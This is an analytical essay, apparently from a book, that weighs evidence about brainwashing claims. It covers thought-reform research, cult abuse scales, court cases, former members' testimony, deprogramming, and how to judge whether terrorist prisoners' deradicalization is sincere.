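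Lifton also wrote that such an environment may offer "an intense peak experience", in which people seem to enter a realm of truth beyond anything they have known. He thought that experiences imposed in this way tend to close people's minds, unlike those that great mystics reach freely and in private. Becoming more closed-minded afterwards would be a useful sign of manipulation, but Lifton did not measure it.

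Lifton warned against easy comparisons. No environment is completely totalist, and many moderate ones show some of the signs. When he described thought reform to teachers at an American women's college, one of them asked whether expecting students to agree that Shakespeare was the greatest English poet was any different. Lifton's example was a university department whose head treats rival theories as unscientific and has influence over students' careers. He thought this came close to totalism, but differed from thought reform because the students could ultimately choose another life. So besides counting the criteria a group meets, an investigator needs to know how severe each practice is and whether people can get away from it.

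### Persuading people who cannot leave

*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) defines its subject as intense and prolonged persuasion of people who cannot escape it, and treats being unable to leave as the defining feature. The psychologist Edgar Schein and his colleagues interviewed 15 American civilians who had been through thought reform in Chinese prisons, some of whom had changed their beliefs while others had resisted. The researchers did not claim that the 15 were representative and asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses.

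They described three stages. In *unfreezing*, captors undermine a prisoner's beliefs and sense of self by cutting him off from everyone who used to support them. In *changing*, the prisoner learns a new way of seeing things, often from cellmates who are further along. In *refreezing*, other people's approval stabilizes the new outlook. Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960) gives an example of the second stage. A prisoner who had written home about a trip through farmland might come to see that the letter could have given America useful economic information. By the captors' standards he had been a spy, so his confession could be sincere.

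This kind of conversion was rare. Schein guessed that no more than 50 Westerners had gone through the full process, and few of them still held Communist views when they were released. Almost no American prisoners of war in Korea converted ideologically, although many collaborated by signing peace petitions or making broadcasts. Some of the civilians whose beliefs had changed wondered afterward how they could have believed what they had said in prison. Others remained grateful to their captors for helping them reform, so gratitude doesn't prove that the process was fair.

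*Coercive Persuasion* treats the three stages as morally neutral and finds parallels in convents, military academies, hospitals, college fraternities and revival meetings. A novice who gives up her clothes and has her head shaved is also leaving an old self behind. Alcoholics Anonymous skips the first stage by accepting only people who are already desperate. Some of these places can also be hard to leave. A young person who quits a religious order after six months may be physically free to go, but everyone will see quitting as a moral failure.

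In *Empowerment, coercive persuasion and organizational learning*, Schein (1999) later applied the idea to companies that require employees to rethink basic assumptions. He argued that this becomes coercive persuasion if employees are not free to leave when the process becomes painful. This test is useful, but it separates the convent from the prison less clearly than most people would want. The obvious difference between the two is that the novice knew what she was joining.

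### Persuasion without prison walls

Margaret Singer, the psychologist who was an expert for Molko and Leal, made this kind of knowledge central. In *The process of brainwashing*, she argues that thought reform doesn't require confinement or violence, which can even be counterproductive. She says it requires six conditions: the group keeps people unaware that it plans to change them, controls their time and surroundings, makes them feel powerless and dependent, suppresses their old behaviour, rewards new behaviour, and teaches a closed system in which any critic is wrong.

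Singer set her conditions beside Lifton's themes in a table. Two conditions, suppressing old behaviour and keeping people unaware of the plan, have no matching theme. Suppressing old behaviour was certainly part of thought reform in China, but Lifton's prisoners knew that their captors wanted to change them. Singer was therefore describing something different, even though she used many of the same terms. Singer and Lalich's *The Process of Brainwashing, Psychological Coercion, and Thought Reform* makes the same distinction in a comparison of five kinds of influence. Education encourages teacher and pupil to question each other, whereas thought reform changes people without their knowledge.

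Several of Singer's examples describe conduct that an outsider could check. One woman objected to telling donors that their money would go to a children's home when it was going to the leader's headquarters. Her team leader replied that the objection showed her "degraded mentality". Another woman asked to visit her dying grandmother, and the group refused, calling the request selfish. Other examples are more ambiguous. A young man at a lecture took off his shoes because everyone else had, lowered his voice and kept his questions to himself. Singer presents this as conforming one small step at a time, but most polite visitors to a mosque or temple would do the same, and at the end of the evening he declined to come back.

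Her treatment of what members say is less convincing. She writes that leaders teach followers that they have chosen freely, so followers deny having been tricked. This may often be true, but it means that a member's statement "I chose this" cannot count as evidence against brainwashing. A more even-handed approach would treat the statement as about equally likely whether or not the member was brainwashed, and look for evidence elsewhere.

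### Scales of psychological abuse

Other researchers turned lists like these into questionnaires. William Chambers, Michael Langone and colleagues published the Group Psychological Abuse Scale in 1994, based on a survey of 308 former members of 101 groups. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together, to reduce 112 statements to 28. These form four subscales, which are compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Respondents rate how well each statement describes their group, from "not at all characteristic" to "very characteristic".

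Some statements describe visible conduct, such as expecting members to give up their education or career goals to work for the group. Another says that the group uses mind control without members' conscious consent, which is what an investigator would be trying to establish. Someone who was told by a counsellor that their group practised mind control could agree with that statement without having observed anything new.

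The subscales' internal consistency, which measures how similarly people answer related questions, was roughly 0.70 to 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. These scores do not show that the questions measure manipulation, since questions about how much people resent their former employer could score just as well.

Carmen Almendros, Álvaro Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues tested a Spanish version on 61 former members and found three sets of related statements instead of four. Rodríguez-Carballeira's team later organised abusive practices under six headings: isolation, control of information, control of personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination in an absolute belief system, and the imposition of a single authority. In 2017 Omar Saldaña and others on the team published the 31-item Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale, based on these headings. It has high internal consistency,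 and its items cover what happened to the respondent rather than what the group was generally like. This is an improvement because two people in the same group may have very different experiences.

Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who became a counsellor, developed the BITE model, which stands for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. His checklist includes regulating sleep, diet and clothing, discouraging contact with critics, teaching techniques that stop unwelcome thoughts, and making members afraid to leave. For his 2020 doctoral dissertation, he surveyed about a thousand people online. Their answers were highly consistent and mainly reflected one underlying dimension, which he called authoritarian control. But armies and monasteries also regulate sleep, diet and clothing, so a group could score high partly because it is openly strict.

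#### The missing comparison

Suppose 80% of unhappy former members give their group a high score on one of these scales. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a researcher also needs to know how often fairly persuaded people would give a high score, which a survey of former members can't show. If 10% would, high scores are eight times as common among the former members, and a high score is strong evidence of manipulation. The likelihood ratio, with fairly persuaded people in the numerator as before, is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. If 80% of fairly persuaded people would give a high score, because the scale mainly detects strict rules, the ratio is 1 and a high score isn't evidence either way.

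The 80% figure is also doubtful, because unhappy former members were not necessarily manipulated. Some may have joined with full knowledge and later regretted it. A sample of unhappy former members also leaves out people who were manipulated and are still content, such as Nadia, the nurse who stayed in the movement after learning who had run her burnout course.

Some studies partly fill the gap. Langone gave the Group Psychological Abuse Scale to former members of the Boston Church of Christ, former Catholics and graduates of InterVarsity, a Christian student organisation. Scores were much higher among the former Boston Church of Christ members. The Spanish team later also surveyed former members who said their groups had not abused them. These comparisons suggest that the scales measure more than religious involvement. However, most Catholics and Christian students live far less regulated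 lives than monks or soldiers. Also, when the same people rate a group's conduct and decide whether it abused them, resentment or loyalty can affect both answers.

A better test would include satisfied current members and people who had left on good terms, and would recruit them from monasteries and armies as well as controversial groups. Researchers could score each group's rules, schedules and recruiting materials without knowing which group they were reading about. The test would also need independent evidence of who had been deceived or coerced, such as court findings based on documents.

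### In court and before the profession

Judges have had to rule on these ideas without such tests. In *Molko*, the Supreme Court of California let fraud claims go forward over the Church's hiding its identity to get people to the retreat, but it rejected a claim of false imprisonment. Leal said she had stayed because members warned that her family would be damned if she left, and the court held that the Constitution protected such warnings as religious speech. The parties later settled, and no jury decided whether coercive persuasion had taken place.

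In the early 1980s, the American Psychological Association asked Singer to form a task force on "deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control", known as DIMPAC. In February 1987, before the task force's report had been fully reviewed, the association joined a brief in *Molko* that argued that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion. It withdrew from the brief the following month, but said that it was not endorsing the opposite view. In May, its Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology rejected the report and warned the task force's members not to imply that the association supported their position.

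Both sides have cited this episode selectively. The board took no position, so Singer's supporters cannot call the report the association's view, and her critics cannot claim that the board declared brainwashing a myth. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe later sued the association and the American Sociological Association, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them, but the courts dismissed their suits.

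The episode influenced the ruling in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with mail fraud over false claims for money from shareholder settlements. He pleaded insanity and said that the Church of Scientology had subjected him to thought reform. The federal court in northern California applied the rule of the time, which admitted a scientific theory only if the relevant experts generally accepted it. The court found no such acceptance of Singer and Ofshe's theory as applied to religious groups that did not use physical force. It barred Ofshe from testifying and allowed Singer to discuss Fishman's mental state, but not to base her testimony on thought reform.

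Fishman needed a scientific theory to show that outside influence had made him legally insane, whereas Molko could point to a lie about who had invited him to dinner. The lie was easier to prove because it did not depend on what had happened in Molko's mind. *Fishman* therefore did not rule out manipulation by religious groups. Reichert, Richardson and Thomas report that brainwashing claims have continued to fail American courts' requirements for scientific evidence, though lawyers now also make them in custody and terrorism cases. The sociologist Stephen Kent's *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2008) reports that a similar defence did little to help members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

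France has given the idea a firmer place in law. A 2001 law punishes people who abuse someone's weakness, including weakness caused by psychological subjection. In May 2024 France made it a separate offence to put or keep someone in that state through serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair judgment, but only if this causes serious harm.

Cases in 2025 again depended largely on conduct. In March the Tokyo District Court ordered the Unification Church's legal entity in Japan to be dissolved because followers had unlawfully pressed people for donations over many years. The Church appealed. In June a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted two former leaders of OneTaste, a company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", of conspiring to obtain forced labour. Prosecutors had accused them of using surveillance, indoctrination and emotional and economic abuse. American law on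 forced labour covers psychological and financial harm, so the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had been brainwashed.

### The academic dispute

Scholars who reject brainwashing theory often begin by criticizing its evidence. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson points out that Lifton studied 40 people and described only 11 in detail, while Schein's main sample had 15. He also argues that later writers exaggerated their findings. Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins call Lifton's and Schein's position "soft determinism" because it leaves room for personal history and choice. They contrast it with the "hard determinism" of Singer and Ofshe, who in their view portrayed recruits almost as robots. That label is too strong for some of Singer's statements, since she wrote that the techniques do not work on everyone and that their effects are not permanent.

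Richardson adds that Lifton did not want his work used in legal attacks on cults. But in *Cult Formation* (1991), Lifton himself listed his eight criteria as methods that cults commonly use. He also recalled that deprogrammers had used his chapter on the criteria, and that cult leaders had studied it, supposedly to show that their own groups were different.

Critics point to how many members leave, as well as to the low joining rates Barker found. Richardson reports that more than 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over about 25 years, but that it had only about 3,000 adult members when he wrote. He also cites research in which membership reduced distress and drug use. These findings are hard to reconcile with a technique that reliably captures people and ruins their lives. They are weaker evidence about whether recruiters lied, because people can benefit from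 joining a group that deceived them.

Benjamin Zablocki, who studied how hard it is to leave groups, defended a narrower theory. He described brainwashing as a process that turns some existing members into "deployable agents", who keep obeying a leader without supervision. The process can fail, but if a group loses many members, that is evidence against any claim that it works on most of them. To test this theory, researchers would need to identify the members exposed to the process and compare how obedient they and other members are later.

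Kent defended the term by pointing to one institution, Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force, a disciplinary programme for members of its full-time religious order. He concluded from documents and former members' accounts that it combined confinement, hard labour and forced confessions. The Church describes the programme as voluntary religious rehabilitation. If Kent's account is accurate, the programme resembles the Chinese prisons more than a weekend retreat does. But an investigator can condemn confinement and forced labour without first deciding whether they changed anyone's beliefs.

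Part of the disagreement is about what "brainwashing" means. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* asks whether it refers to a mental condition or a social programme. A group might run such a programme but rarely produce the condition, so both sides could be partly right. Rebecca Moore, whose two sisters and nephew died at Jonestown, objects in *The Brainwashing Myth* that people use the word only for groups they dislike and do not call soldiers brainwashed. Introvigne writes in *Brainwashing* that a solid majority of scholars of religion reject the theory. But a person can reject it without approving of deception or forced isolation.

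### Practices that both sides can check

Both sides can observe and condemn deception about identity. An investigator can check for it by comparing what recruiters told people with the group's own records. It is an especially useful sign of manipulation because strict institutions do not need to deceive recruits about who they are. Army recruiters wear uniforms, and a monastery can tell a novice about its vows.

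Confinement leaves evidence such as locked doors, confiscated passports and witnesses. Armies also restrict movement and can punish deserters, so an investigator should ask whether recruits agreed to the restrictions beforehand and whether the law limits how officers enforce them. The same standard applies to the group's opponents. The deprogrammers who abducted Molko confined him to change his beliefs, whatever they thought of the Church.

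*Cutting off outside contact* differs from choosing solitude. A nun may agree to receive few letters, but someone whose letters are secretly withheld has not agreed to this. Schein describes how the Chinese gave prisoners of war in Korea only letters that contained bad news or nothing important. When a man asked about his mail, they usually said that none had come, falsely suggesting that his family had forgotten him.

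*Punishing questions* perhaps affects reasoning most directly, because it discourages people from finding out that they are wrong. An officer may reasonably refuse to debate an order in battle, and a teacher may stop a pupil from interrupting, but it is harder to justify depriving people of food, sleep, friends or status for asking at a suitable time whether a teaching is true. An investigator can read the group's written rules and ask several members separately what happened the last time someone disagreed.

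Satisfied members can provide much of this information without seeing themselves as victims. Nadia may never accept that the organisers manipulated her, but she can still say that their leaflet did not name the movement, and anyone with a copy can check.

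## What do the accounts of people who left show?

People who have left a group can also describe what it did, and they no longer risk punishment for talking. Many say that the group manipulated them, sometimes after years of saying that it had enlightened them. They have seen the group from both inside and outside, which is a reason to trust their later judgment over their earlier one, though it may not be a sufficient reason.

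*The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes how Linda Epstein reversed her position on the Hare Krishna movement twice in 1975. In March, when she was a 19-year-old devotee, her parents tricked her into entering a hotel room, where the deprogrammer Ted Patrick and his associates began to deprogram her. After three nights she signed a prepared statement that the movement's leaders had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents if ordered to. The statement also asked the authorities to remove her if the movement ever got her back, "regardless of what I may say or do at the time". She returned to the movement that December, swore that she had done so by choice, and said that she had signed the statement under duress.

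A person's later verdict is more reliable than an earlier one only if they have learned something relevant in between. If the latest verdict were always correct, the deprogrammers would have been right from March to December and wrong from then on. Suppose Nadia, the nurse who joined a movement after a free course on burnout, discovers that its organisers let only grateful participants speak. She then has a new reason to change her mind. If she has merely moved in with people who call the movement a cult, she has no new evidence.

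In her statement, Epstein also told everyone in advance to ignore anything she might later say in the movement's favour. Nadia's movement did much the same when it warned her that doctors would attack its founder.

### Studies that compare ways of leaving

In the 1980s several researchers asked whether former members' judgments of their groups depended on how they had left. Trudy Solomon published a survey of former Unification Church members in 1981. Robbins writes in *Constructing cultist mind control* that her results suggest deprogramming and therapy led people to reinterpret their experiences as brainwashing. Richardson adds that these former members often adopted the views deprogrammers use to justify their work.

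Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left without outside intervention, 15 each from the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God. They chose one of four descriptions of how they now felt. About 67% chose "wiser for the experience", 9% chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7% chose "angry". Wright concluded that 91% considered their participation entirely voluntary, but that figure appears to include everyone who did not choose "duped/brainwashed". Someone who thinks recruiters lied to them may also feel wiser for the experience. Wright noted that a few people who chose "wiser" regarded joining as a mistake from which they had salvaged something.

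The psychologist Arthur Dole raised further objections in a 1991 *Book Review* of Wright's later monograph. Wright had found his leavers through campus advertisements and through people who answered them, and he had not asked how the groups recruited them. The leavers had also had little contact with critics of cults, so they were unlikely to use terms such as "mind control". Dole showed that he could select quotations from the same interviews to support the opposite conclusion. One person, for example, recalled hearing that anyone who left was "spiritually dead". But Dole defined brainwashing as "a process of manipulation, social influence, or control", which is broad enough to include ordinary persuasion, such as a sermon.

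James Lewis surveyed 154 former members of controversial groups for *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986). The more contact they had with the *anti-cult movement*, a network of parents, counsellors and campaigners, the more likely they were to describe their old group in the movement's terms. Lewis called the correlation high and said it replicated Solomon's finding. In *Post-Involvement Attitudes*, he adds that the more limited data he later gathered from former members of two other groups were generally positive.

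In 1979 Ungerleider and Wellisch published *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, a study of 50 people who had contacted them about deprogramming. They used interviews and psychological tests to compare four groups: members who feared deprogramming, members who had gone through it and returned to the cult, people who had left after it, and people who had left without it. They found no mental illness in the legal sense. The groups differed in how long they had belonged to a cult, how strongly they had resisted deprogramming, and whether their parents' marriages had lasted. So people who left by different routes also differed in other ways, some of which could have affected what they later said.

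In a 2009 Spanish study, Carmen Almendros and colleagues questioned 101 former members of 27 groups. Kent and Swanson emphasise that reports of abuse did not differ between those who left on their own and those who left after outside intervention. Contact with cult-awareness associations made no detectable difference either. But the participants had all identified themselves as former members of abusive groups. Their average score on an abuse scale was about 104 out of 140, where any score above 81 counts as abusive. People who left contented were unlikely to volunteer, so the study could not show whether counselling turns them into critics.

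### Why the verdicts might differ

In her research review *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) found repeated evidence that deprogrammed leavers condemned their groups more than voluntary leavers did. There are at least three possible explanations. Counsellors may have taught people a story about brainwashing. They may have given people the facts and vocabulary to recognise something that had really happened. Or deprogrammed leavers may have differed from the start, perhaps because their groups treated them worse or their families were more alarmed.

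Lewis's correlation fits all three. Angry people may seek out an anti-cult organisation, and the organisation may then make them angrier. Dole's point about vocabulary doesn't settle the matter either, since people can learn words that describe their experience accurately or distort it.

A better study would begin when people leave, before anyone has counselled them. It would need independent evidence, such as recruiting materials, of whether each person's group had deceived them. A counselling service with a waiting list could choose at random who starts first, though nobody could ethically assign people to abduction. The researchers would then ask everyone whether their group had manipulated them. The percentages in this table are invented.

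| | Says yes, among people the group deceived | Says yes, among people it did not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **Still on the waiting list** | 30% | 10% |
| **After counselling, if it teaches a story** | 70% | 50% |
| **After counselling, if it aids recognition** | 70% | 10% |
| **After counselling, if only the people differed** | 30% | 10% |

Counselling that teaches leavers a story makes their verdicts less informative. For leavers on the waiting list, the likelihood ratio for saying yes is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, so a yes is moderate evidence of deception. If counselling merely teaches a story, the ratio rises to 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, and a yes is much weaker evidence. If counselling helps leavers recognise deception, the ratio falls to 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14, and a yes is stronger evidence than it was before counselling. Real counselling might well do some of both.

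None of the exit studies used this design. Most surveys of former members also leave out people whose deprogramming failed. In a 1982 questionnaire, parents described 62 forcible deprogrammings, and in 23 of them the person returned to the group, at least temporarily. Only six of those 23 later left. Richardson remarks that a deprogramming could be defined as successful when the person comes to accept that the group brainwashed them. By that definition, everyone who was successfully deprogrammed would say they had been brainwashed, whatever the group had done.

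### How the choice of sample changes the picture

Two surveys show how much results can depend on which former members researchers find. Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and their colleague Coggins published one in 1986, and Michael Langone carried out the other a few years later. Both used *snowball sampling*, in which participants help recruit others. Langone (2005) compared the results.

| | Conway, Siegelman and Coggins | Langone |
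|---|---|---|
| **Former members** | 426 | 308 |
| **Groups they had left** | 48 | 101 |
| **Went through deprogramming** | About 70% | 13% |
| **From the Unification Church** | 44% | 5% |
| **From the five largest groups in the sample** | 76% | 33% |
| **Average time in the group** | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |

Suppose that 80% of deprogrammed leavers and 10% of all other leavers say that their group brainwashed them. If 70% of a sample had been deprogrammed, as in the first survey, 59% of the sample would say so, compared with only 19% if 13% had been deprogrammed, as in the second. The difference would come entirely from who answered, but a reader could conclude that cults had become much less manipulative or that one team had made a mistake.

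Langone thinks the earlier sample reflects the people who shaped critics' ideas in the late 1970s and 1980s. Many were parents whose children had joined the Unification Church through Boonville, where recruitment was unusually systematic, and they came to associate all cults with brainwashing. He suspects that critics' views later became more nuanced mainly because different people were coming for help, though he would like to credit researchers' warnings about biased samples. By the late 1980s, few cases still came from the Unification Church, and more people were coming who had left other kinds of groups on their own.

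Sociologists who relied on current members had a biased sample too. It left out everyone the group had driven away, and some groups chose which members and homes outsiders could see.

### Are former members credible?

Some scholars went further and treated critical former members as generally unreliable witnesses, often calling them *apostates*, a term for leavers who campaign against their old group. In 1979 David Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia wrote that it did not matter whether apostates' "atrocity stories" were true, because the three wanted to explain how the stories turned the public against a movement. That is a reasonable way to study propaganda, but it gives no reason to think the stories are false.

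Bryan Wilson, a leading British sociologist of sects, argued that the media gave apostates too much attention, especially when they described themselves as victims of manipulation. In 1994 he wrote that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat apostates as reliable. Kent and Swanson point out that he made this statement in a booklet published by Scientology. Their own article appeared in a journal of an organisation critical of cults, the International Cultic Studies Association, so readers have reason to examine both closely.

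Kent and Swanson tested Wilson's position against two legal disputes. In one, an English grandmother sought custody of her grandchild, whose mother belonged to The Family, formerly the Children of God. The judge, Alan Ward, knew that anti-cult groups had helped the grandmother gather evidence, and he said in his 1995 ruling that he had been on guard against exaggeration. He was especially wary of one witness, the founder's granddaughter, whose aunt was campaigning to destroy the group. When she described an exorcism members had performed on her, he began to think her account could not all be true. Later he read what appeared to be the group's own transcript and found that she had been moderate in her complaints.

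Several current members did worse. In a video made for an Australian court, a man gave a tour of a house and garden in England that he falsely presented as his family's home. The group also denied making certain sexual videos until the grandmother produced the tapes. Ward found a "pervasive tendency" among members to be less than fully truthful. He did not think they were all cynical, and described one evasive woman as essentially sincere but unable to believe that her well-meant actions had done harm.

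Kent and Swanson slightly overstate the contrast. They say that a witness whose "histrionics" failed to convince the judge was a current member, but Ward listed that witness on the grandmother's side. He also thought that another of her witnesses gave too bleak an account.

The other dispute involved the Gentle Wind Project, a group in Maine that sold "healing instruments" for repairing an energy field around the body. Jim Bergin and Judy Garvey left after 17 years and wrote online that the group had misused money, manipulated people and never done proper scientific studies. Gentle Wind sued them twice. A court dismissed the first suit, and the second ended in a settlement that let them keep their website. In 2006 the group's leaders signed a consent decree with the state of Maine. The decree found that they had wrongly presented the instruments as scientifically proven and had mishandled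 charitable funds.

The decree supports what Bergin and Garvey said about the research and, broadly, the money. But it followed an agreement rather than a trial, and one leader later said she signed because she was exhausted and could not afford to continue. It also did not address whether the group had manipulated anyone.

Two cases are enough to refute a rule that courts should never believe former members, but they cannot show that former members are usually more accurate than current ones, particularly since Kent and Swanson chose the cases. The remaining disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Bitter Winter, an online magazine that often defends new religious movements, argues that contact with anti-cult groups decisively shapes apostates' stories, but accepts that not everything they report is false.

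Two nineteenth-century books show why it is better to check each account. Maria Monk's *Awful Disclosures* (1836), supposedly a former nun's memoir of a Montreal convent, was fiction. *Wife No. 19* (1875), by Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young, was just as hostile, but historians have confirmed many of its claims. These include its account of an 1856 migration in which at least 220 Mormons died while hauling their belongings west in handcarts.

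### Deprogramming as a second conversion

Deprogramming is also a deliberate attempt to change someone's beliefs. In the 1970s, Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall compared it with exorcism and thought reform in *Deprogramming*, while Margaret Singer called it "an intense period of information giving". Robbins argues that both sides apply a double standard. Critics of cults tend to judge what happens in a group from the outside, but judge deprogramming from the point of view of the people who welcome it. Defenders of the groups do the reverse. He notes that former members praised the warm, family-like atmosphere of the centres where they recovered after deprogramming, and asks whether this too could be called love-bombing.

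Leaving can also feel like waking up. Someone who learns where the donations went may suddenly understand why the leaders avoided the question. If a deprogrammer then tells them that the group brainwashed them, that claim may seem truer because of that insight, as unrelated claims did in the anagram experiments. They can then use brainwashing to explain the rest of their time in the group, including the parts they enjoyed. That explanation may be right, but the feeling that everything fits is no better evidence for it than it was for the group's beliefs.

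So any marker of manipulation has to apply to leaving a group as well as joining one. Epstein's parents tricked her into entering the room, and someone else prepared the statement she signed. David Molko, a Unification Church member, was abducted. These are all process markers, and they count against the deprogrammers just as they would against a church. Outcome markers also apply in both directions, so an interviewer who asks members to state the critics' best case should also ask former members to state the movement's case in terms that members would accept.

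Even people who leave freely don't always reason their way out. James Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church in the 1980s and found that they had seldom left because they rejected its doctrine. They were more often tired, badly fed or resentful of harsh leaders, and many finally left on impulse, after a chance conversation or because they were homesick. These can be excellent reasons to leave a group, but they don't show whether its doctrine is true.

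A person who leaves a group through unfair pressure can still end up with a warranted belief. For example, deprogrammers might lock a man in a motel room and show him genuine accounts of how the leader misspent his donations.

### Events and causes

Former members' testimony is most useful when investigators separate the events from their effects. This table gives examples of statements Nadia might make if she left.

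| Statement | How an investigator could check it |
|---|---|
| "The leaflet did not name the movement." | Find a copy. |
| "The talks lasted fifteen hours a day." | Compare the timetable with other guests' accounts. |
| "I was too tired to think clearly." | Look for messages or diary entries from that weekend. These may help, but they cannot settle it. |
| "I would never have joined if they had told me." | See how similar people respond to an honest invitation. This gives a rate for the group, not an answer about her. |
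| "They controlled my mind." | Ask what she means, then check the specific claims. |

The first two statements describe events, and Nadia's anger or gratitude has little effect on whether anyone can verify them. The others are partly or wholly about causes. Her memory of her earlier beliefs may have shifted, and Barker notes that people's accounts of joining and leaving tend to become more selective with time. A counsellor could also have given her an explanation that she now sincerely remembers as her own.

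A witness may describe events well but be unable to establish what caused them. In the English custody case, one woman said that as a child she had come to accept sexual abuse because the founder's writings approved of it. Ward found her detailed evidence impressive, and a court could read the writings for itself. Her explanation is entirely plausible, but the court could not directly examine the writings' effect on her.

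It therefore makes sense to ask current and former members separately about specific events before asking for their overall judgments. If both say that recruiters hid the movement's name, loyalty cannot explain the current member's answer, and resentment probably doesn't explain the former member's. They may still never agree on whether the weekend was enlightening or manipulative.

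## Can outsiders tell real deradicalization from compliance?

Prisoners convicted of terrorism may be released earlier if they say they have changed their minds, whereas people who leave a religious movement usually gain little by saying so. Psychologists, probation officers and judges therefore need to know whether a prisoner's change of mind is real, but a prisoner who is lying will describe it in much the same words as one who is sincere.

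### Giving up violence without giving up the cause

Officials often call any move away from terrorism deradicalization, but Horgan (2008) argues in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?* that much of it is only disengagement. People may stop taking part in attacks because police arrest them, leaders give them another job or they want to start a family, and they can do so without giving up the beliefs that justified the violence. Between 2006 and 2008, Horgan interviewed former members of extremist movements around the world. Almost all had disengaged, but in Horgan's judgment none had deradicalized. One of them, a preacher in Lebanon, found the word "deradicalization" offensive because he saw nothing wrong with being radical.

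These interviewees show that people can give up violence without changing their beliefs. They were not a random sample, so they can't show how common this is.

Practitioners disagree about what counts as success. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, interviewed 12 people who run programmes in Europe and North America. Some counted it as a success if a client turned up and stayed. Others wanted extremist thinking to change, while one said that people who get help "still have their own viewpoint". Maiberg takes the stricter view because she thinks a threat of violence remains as long as the ideology does. But she also says practitioners need help to make sure clients aren't lying about what they think, and suggests that they speak of "progress", because disengagement is easier to prove.

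If a programme only asks prisoners to give up violence, staff can judge them largely by what they do. Once release depends on a change of belief, staff have to judge sincerity, and prisoners have a reason to fake it. Horgan notes that some programmes require only an apparent shift in attitude and behaviour for release.

### How programmes try to change belief

One method is argument. In Yemen, the now discontinued Committee for Dialogue sent Islamic clerics to debate imprisoned jihadists, and other countries copied parts of the scheme. Maiberg describes similar religious discussions in Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Sudan, where clerics covered subjects such as jihad and when one Muslim may accuse another of apostasy. The Saudi programme also involved prisoners' families and helped men find work and marry.

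Western programmes tend to be more cautious about religion because their governments worry about interfering with freedom of thought. Many rely on mentors. The practitioners Maiberg interviewed went bowling with clients, took them to the employment office and helped them move house. They also talked about ideology, often once a client trusted them. Some programmes add therapy, but *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, a 2025 review, found that most describe it only vaguely, as "psychological counseling or support". Others therefore can't tell what to copy from a programme that works.

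Another approach starts from why people join. Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues argue in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* that a major motive is the *quest for significance*, the desire to matter and be respected. Humiliation or the prospect of becoming a hero can awaken this desire. An ideology then presents violence as the way to earn significance, and friends or comrades confirm that view. On this theory, a programme can make violence less attractive by giving people another way to matter, such as a trade or a family that depends on them.

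A carpenter's pride in his work is not evidence against the ideology he used to follow. He may have dropped the ideology without finding anything wrong with it, just as some Unification Church members left because they were tired or homesick. But if he believed it mainly because it made him feel important, he may be better able to assess it once he no longer needs it for that feeling.

### The Tamil Tigers study

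The best-known test of this theory comes from Sri Lanka. In 2009 the government defeated the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who had fought since 1983 for an independent Tamil state. It then put thousands of surrendered members through rehabilitation, which according to the McCain Institute included education, vocational training, and psychological and social support.

In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, Webber and colleagues (2018) first followed about 600 male detainees, most of whom had the full deradicalization programme, while a smaller comparison group had very little of it. The men answered questionnaires about how insignificant they felt and how far they supported extremism, including armed struggle. After a year, support for extremism had fallen among those who had the full programme. Detainees who felt less insignificant also tended to support extremism less and to feel less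 nostalgia for their days with the Tamil Tigers. In a second study, people who had completed the programme and gone home expressed less extreme views than other Tamils living in the community.

Compliance could also produce these results, though the McCain Institute reasonably treats them as evidence that the programme deradicalized former terrorists. In the first study, the government that had defeated the men was still holding them. In the second, former detainees had more to fear from a wrong answer than neighbours who had never been detained, so they may just have been more careful. Compliance could also explain the link with significance, since a man who wants to please will say both that he feels respected and that he rejects violence.

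No one randomly assigned the detainees to the full or minimal programme, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The Tigers had also lost the war, and a programme might work less well for people whose organisation is still recruiting.

A *list experiment* could partly solve the problem of careful answers. Researchers would give half of the detainees four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "armed struggle is justified". Each detainee would say only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of detainees would agree with the extra statement, though nobody would have had to admit it. If only 10% agreed when asked directly, then about 20% were hiding their view. The method produces estimates only for groups, so it could show that some detainees in a programme were feigning change, but not which ones.

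### What reoffending rates can show

Webber and colleagues measured attitudes partly because earlier evidence consisted of experts' impressions and possibly flawed reoffending rates. Such rates can be misleading. Saudi officials at first reported almost no reoffending, but in 2009 they published a list of 85 wanted men, 11 of whom had gone through the country's rehabilitation programme after returning from the American prison at Guantanamo Bay.

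Terrorist reoffending in Europe seems to be low. According to British government figures, 196 people convicted of terrorism offences left prison in England and Wales between 2013 and 2019, and six of them (3%) were convicted of terrorism again in that time. Thomas Renard found in 2020 that fewer than 5% of 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium had returned to it. These figures cover everyone released, whether or not they took part in a programme.

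When few people reoffend anyway, even a useless programme can look successful. If 3% of released prisoners would reoffend without help, and a programme with no effect had 50 graduates, there would be about a 22% chance that none of them reoffended. Programmes can also improve their figures by accepting only prisoners who seem cooperative.

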